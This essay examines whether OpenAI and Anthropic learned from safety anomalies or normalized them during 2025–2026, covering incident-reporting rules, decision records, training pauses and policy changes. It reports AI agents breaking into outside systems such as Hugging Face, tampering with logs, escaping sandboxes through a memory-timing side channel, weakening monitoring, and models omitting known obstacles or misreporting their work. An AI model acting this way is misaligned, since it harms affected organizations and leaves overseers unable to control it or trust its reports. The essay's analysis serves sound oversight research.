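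OpenAI can explain a decision in a few sentences when it chooses to. *Poznámky k vydaniu*, the Slovak version of its product release notes, announces that ChatGPT's two older voice modes will end on 11 December 2026. The company says that practically everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses the replacement, and that it wants to focus on improving that mode. It adds that live video will keep using one of the old modes until the replacement can handle it. A similar note about Luna's factual errors would have been only slightly longer.

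The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. It concentrates on each company's flagship model, so it is a poor guide to whether companies explain routine updates. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed the questions and added companies between those editions, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

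A new release can also make an outside review out of date. On 4 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed the public summary of the data OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6 Luna. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 66 for usefulness. Two days later OpenAI released another model with the same name. The assessment covered the July version, but free users of ChatGPT received the August version.

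### Models that outsiders can no longer test

If a company doesn't explain an update, an outsider can sometimes investigate by testing the old and new versions, but only while both are available. A researcher repeating the three-week experiment on flattering chatbots with the 7 October version of Luna would have had one day to spare before that version left ordinary use. Some older models remain available through the API, but a researcher then has to find out whether the API version matches the one people used in ChatGPT.

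In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had publicly released. This is a valuable protection against losing evidence, because a future investigator could check whether an old model already had a fault.

However, Anthropic did not promise outsiders access to those copies. An investigator would also need the system prompt, tools, settings and filters from the time. Testing would not reveal whether Anthropic's staff had known about a fault or why they had accepted it.

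### What incident rules capture

Governments have begun to require some records, but mainly of harm. California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, makes developers report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk by its potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
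- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The first three conditions require actual harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Officials presumably thought the attack did not meet the fourth condition either, although some agents had tried to tamper with logs.

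OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation of such an incident or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. GovAI points out that the public heard about the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the AI companies themselves. Several places already had reporting laws, so those laws were evidently missing a lot.

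GovAI recommends seven changes. Governments should require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use. Independent investigators should examine the serious ones. It should be easier to establish whose agent did something; in the Hugging Face case, this took OpenAI nine days. Developers should have to preserve specified data and make plans for fixing failures. Someone should later check those plans, and the lessons should be shared with other companies. GovAI also wants to try a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.

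These changes would bring AI closer to aviation's reporting systems and would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Most of them would improve the record of what happened, but they still wouldn't cover the Luna update, because nothing unexpected occurred. OpenAI measured the errors, published the results and released the model as planned. Incident rules are designed to catch surprises, so they can miss standards drifting through decisions that the people involved consider normal.

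Two of the recommendations could help document companies' decisions. A repair plan would show what a company intended to do about a fault, and a later check would show whether it did so. The rule on preserving data could cover release reviews and staff objections as well as transcripts. If regulators asked only for transcripts, an investigator could reconstruct in detail what an agent did over a week and still not know who had let it keep running.

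A requirement to keep such records might also make people write less candidly. Leon Ray called the O-ring design "unacceptable" in a memo that investigators could quote nine years later. An employee of an AI company who expects a lawsuit may choose a milder word or make a phone call instead. The safe harbour might reduce this problem, but only if it protects candid internal discussion as well as the final report.

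### What a decision record would need

A decision record can be short, perhaps a page for most updates, and many updates wouldn't need one. A company could fill one in whenever it knowingly releases a version that is worse on some measure it cares about.

| Field | What someone could check later |
|---|---|
| The exact version, with its system prompt, tools, settings and filters | Whether a new test uses the same system |
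| The known fault, its measured size and the uncertainty | Whether the company accepted larger faults over time |
| The written standard in force, and the limit chosen before testing | Whether the fault broke the rule, or the rule changed |
| Results against the first version, the best version so far and the current one | Whether small declines added up, or the company chose a convenient baseline |
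| The expected benefit, with a measurement | Whether the trade was worth making |
| The reason for accepting the fault, and any new evidence for it | Whether the decision relied mainly on an earlier acceptance |
| Who would use the version, and who could be harmed | Whether the company accepted more risk for some people than for others |
| Who approved it, who objected and what answer they got | Whether warnings reached someone with authority |
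| The date or result that would reopen the decision | Whether anyone went back to it |

The standard needs its own field because it also changes. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It clarified how models should handle false premises, added a section on being clear about their limits, and removed guidance it considered outdated. If a model's answer breaks the July rules but satisfies the August ones, a later reader has to know which rules the reviewers were using.

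No single record can reveal drift. Suppose a company made these four decisions about a chatbot's factual errors in one year:

| Month | Error rate approved | Limit in force | Reason for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.3% | 6.5% | Within the limit |
| March | 6.9% | 7.0% | Company raised the limit after reviewers found that most of the extra errors were harmless |
| June | 7.6% | 7.0% | Exception, because the increase was similar to March's |
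| September | 8.3% | 8.5% | Company raised the limit to reflect recent versions |

No increase is larger than 0.7 points, and a manager could defend each one. The March decision may even have been right, since the reviewers had looked at the errors and learned something from them. In June the company cited March's increase as a precedent without checking whether the new errors were also harmless. By September it had made the exception the standard, much as NASA did when it added each scorched O-ring to its experience base. Someone with only the error rates could see that the chatbot was getting worse, but not that the company had stopped looking for new evidence after March.

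## Have AI developers been learning from anomalies or growing used to them?

Outsiders rarely learn why a company accepted a fault, but they can see when it changed its safety rules and what happened just before. Barkett and colleagues' partial test therefore treats changes that follow new safety information as a sign of learning and changes that follow a rival's launch as a sign of normalization. By this test, OpenAI and Anthropic learned a good deal in the second half of 2026, but mainly from failures they could hardly ignore.

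### Why the test is only partial

Barkett and colleagues want researchers to record whether each revision of a company's safety policies makes them stricter or looser, then compare the revision dates with those of incidents and competitive events. If companies are normalizing anomalies, Barkett and colleagues expect the policies' wording to become more permissive and companies to keep clauses that let them adjust their rules to competition. If companies are learning from anomalies, the team expects them to refine or strengthen their capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards.

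It is often impossible to tell from the dates which of the two explanations is right. Suppose rivals launch an important model every seven weeks, about as often as a new model took first place in Epoch AI's ranking. If a researcher counts any revision within four weeks after a launch as a response to it, 57 percent of revisions would count by chance. In the summer of 2026, many of those revisions would also have followed a safety incident.

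Whether a company loosens or tightens a rule doesn't reliably show whether it is learning from anomalies. It might loosen a rule because it has good evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, or tighten one because a rival's accident has alarmed customers. It can also grow used to faults without changing its rules. OpenAI's decision to release the GPT-6 Luna update with more factual errors would not appear in a study of policy documents, so the evidence has to include releases and pauses as well.

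Barkett and colleagues would add accounts by former employees to the timeline, naming Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI. They say several such accounts describe standards eroding through releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. David Robinson's criticism now adds to these accounts. People who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff, but they may have seen decisions that outsiders could not.

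### A jailbreak fault and a dropped pledge

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI added new tests. In December, it released GPT-5.2 Instant despite finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, though better than the version from 3 October. In the system card, OpenAI blamed some of the errors on the automated grader and called the rest a regression that it would "investigate for future updates".

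OpenAI's decision could be read as learning from an anomaly, since it found a modest decline and told the public, or as growing used to one, since it knew about the fault, released the model anyway and left the explanation for later. One such decision doesn't settle the question. It would matter more if OpenAI kept putting off explanations this way in later system cards.

Anthropic's policy change two months later is better evidence for the pessimists. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very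 close to what Barkett and colleagues predict under normalization, since the rule became looser and now depends on what rivals do.

Anthropic could argue that pausing alone does little good if a less careful company takes the lead. It also built the new policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may give outsiders more to check. And it made the change openly rather than letting its standards drift. But future managers will start from the looser rule, and some may never have worked under the old one.

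### The pauses of July and August

Early in July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused an outage on an internal server. OpenAI blocked a route the agents could use to gain more access, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had resumed testing after making fixes, much as NASA closed a foam anomaly in 1983 because it had repaired the tiles.

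OpenAI's response to the attack went much further. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI says its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

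The order of events suggests that OpenAI was learning from anomalies, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework already committed it to pausing development at that level.

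The attack seems more likely than the framework to have caused the pause, unless OpenAI had earlier evidence about Astra. Later news reports date the pause to late July, and OpenAI concluded only on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. If the framework did cause the pause, OpenAI kept a promise it had made before it knew what it would have to give up, which would be good evidence against normalization.

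Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The revision followed safety information, but a rewrite can relax old rules as well as add new ones, so the announcement alone doesn't show that the company learned from that information.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic had recently found that its own models had broken into other organizations' systems. It may also have learned from OpenAI's attack, just as airlines became safer after other airlines' accidents. A researcher using Barkett and colleagues' test should therefore count a rival's accident as safety information rather than as a competitive event.

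### A faster alarm in September

On 20 September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Fortune report that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes but that staff did not stop the training until two and a half hours later.

This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack. But in August, the company had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If the September alert had that priority, staff took several times as long to act as the rule allowed.

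OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models more widely. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company would not resume until it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed. The article links the pause to incidents on US government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* links it to the escape on 20 September.

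Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the pause from 20 September. If the wider pause began only when OpenAI announced it at the end of that week, much of the training stopped for less than a week.

The main condition for resuming frontier training was that it have no internet access. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and in one experiment they passed information between isolated environments through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found.

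This is some of the best evidence of learning in the sequence. OpenAI removed a source of danger instead of relying only on better monitoring, even though live websites are useful for training agents that will have to work on them. However, the company decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, so outsiders could not question the decision for three weeks. Evaluators also reported that month that agents could have weakened OpenAI's monitoring of the agents' actions, and the evaluators had not verified the company's repairs.

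### A cancelled model and a revised rulebook

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that same September because it had become less honest about its actions and less likely to ask for permission. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which helps a model get more done but may also lead it to keep going when it should stop and ask. Pearl quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company has to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness".

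OpenAI gave up a real benefit by cancelling the release, which counts against normalization. But it cancelled the release the same week it disclosed its agents' behaviour on government websites, when releasing an overreaching agent would have been embarrassing. Customers also wouldn't want a model that misreported its work. So we can't tell from this decision what OpenAI would do about a less conspicuous fault when it was under less scrutiny.

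In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec again. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which users cannot override, to the user level, which they can explicitly override. That seems looser, although an AI model Mowshowitz consulted predicted little change in practice.

OpenAI also added a stricter root-level rule that models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even if the task seems to be a test. This addresses the kind of mistake a Claude model seems to have made when it submitted practice visa forms to a live website. OpenAI also added a section instructing models to support human oversight and attempts to correct them or shut them down, and a rule forbidding them to get around a restriction by delegating the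 work.

Each rule in the revision needs its own mark, stricter or looser, because a single mark for the whole revision would lose most of this information. The timing suggests that OpenAI was learning from the summer's incidents, but Mowshowitz considers the new document similar to the old one overall. Only testing can show whether models follow the new rules.

### What happened in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. In the summary Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles.

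This fault is similar to one of the reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was how the model reported its work to users. If a model doesn't mention an obstacle, the user may believe a job is finished when it isn't. The system card has a section called "Blocker Deception", presumably about this fault.

The new model may omit things less often than the cancelled one, or its omissions may be less serious. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing both models' scores on the same test. The summary that Mowshowitz quotes compares the new model only with GPT-6 Astra.

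OpenAI was stricter about cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in one internal test, GPT-6.2 Astra successfully attacked known browser flaws in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The company tightened its default limits on risky requests, although it admitted that this blocked some legitimate research and made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work. It accepted this commercial disadvantage while competing with Anthropic for business customers.

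OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusals to offset its weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which is more than it had promised for GPT-5.2 Instant. But it again said only that it was investigating the causes of the omissions.

Anthropic's most recent decision doesn't fit the test well. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. If so, Anthropic tightened its standards as a precaution, and the test would miss that if it looked only for incidents and rival launches.

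The delay seems to have been a real sacrifice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic would recover some of the lost time. The company said it would extend the delay in January if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. In February it had dropped its general pledge to pause, but it was still willing to delay voluntarily. It can also cut a voluntary delay short more easily than one it has promised.

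Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN attributes the difference to competitive pressure.

Neither company has stopped releasing models altogether. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control, and that some might never be released. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers stay below a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear that this is a proposal, not a policy revision.

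### Tens of thousands of episodes

In September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had misbehaved. According to Parekh, these included escapes from closed environments and attempts to get around monitors. Some occurred in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and others in the real world.

The total is little evidence of whether models are getting worse. *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* explains that companies run hundreds of thousands of such tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces thousands of episodes. In one set of tests without the usual safeguards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox or change its settings in 1.5 percent of runs. Anthropic judged all of these attempts low in severity. At that rate, a company would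 need about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 episodes. In another test, the model was given what looked like login details for a public software registry and did something potentially harmful in about half the runs. At that rate, about 20,000 runs would produce the same number of episodes.

The number of episodes a company finds depends on three things:

episodes found = runs × share of runs with misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected

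The figures in this table are invented. In every row after the first, the count is four times as high.

| What changed | Runs | Runs with misbehaviour | Misbehaviour detected | Episodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| More testing | 400,000 | 2% | 20% | 1,600 |
| Worse behaviour | 100,000 | 8% | 20% | 1,600 |
| Better detection | 100,000 | 2% | 80% | 1,600 |
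| More testing, better detection and better behaviour | 400,000 | 1% | 40% | 1,600 |

In the last row, the count quadruples even though the model misbehaves half as often.

The most useful denominator for a rate of misbehaviour is the number of comparable runs, meaning runs with the same kinds of task, tools and permissions. Tests that provoke misbehaviour need a separate rate from ordinary work. Long runs give an agent more opportunities to misbehave, so a rate per hour or per action may be fairer than a rate per run.

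Dividing by the number of runs removes the effect of more testing, but it can't separate worse behaviour from better detection. A company could separate them by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among its transcripts and measuring how many its monitor catches. It could also run its current monitor on old transcripts. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol on the same past tasks came close to a fair test, although Astra's reasoning may have revealed less.

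OpenAI almost certainly got better at detection during this period. It extended its internal monitoring in August, and began monitoring all customers' use of tools with Astra when it released the model in September, so the count would probably have risen even if the models had behaved as before.

The companies also need to define an episode. Parekh relays a report that OpenAI's agents contacted a United Nations data site more than 16,000 times between April and June, which could count as one episode or as 16,000. The number of outside organizations affected also depends on detection, but it is harder to inflate because a company can't raise it just by running more simulated tests. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

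### How far the sequence supports either reading

AI companies may be learning from dramatic failures while growing used to smaller ones. OpenAI repeatedly became stricter after serious incidents, sometimes at considerable sacrifice, and Anthropic did so at least once. This is evidence against the view that companies simply accept each anomaly and carry on. But Anthropic's loosening of its pledge fits the pessimists' account, and OpenAI still released models with smaller faults it had measured.

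The sequence is also short, and most of the stricter measures date from a few months of intense public attention. NASA would have passed a similar test in the two years after Challenger, when it stopped flying and made reforms. Its management later undid many of them.

Future decisions could provide clearer evidence. These would count against the view that the companies are learning:

- OpenAI releases another model that omits known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra, and gives no reason or again says only that it is investigating.
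- It restores live internet access to frontier training soon after a rival's launch, without new evidence that this is safe.
- Anthropic starts the postponed training in January without explaining what has improved.
- A company justifies accepting a fault mainly by saying that it accepted a similar one before.

The view that AI developers are normalizing deviance would lose support if a company tightened a threshold at commercial cost when it had not been embarrassed by a recent incident. OpenAI's cyber limits on GPT-6.2 nearly meet this test, but the summer's attacks were still recent. The view would also lose support if a company held back a model because of a modest fault just after a rival's launch. Another sign against it would be if a company's reviewers judged old cases with the dates removed and rejected faults that the company had once accepted.
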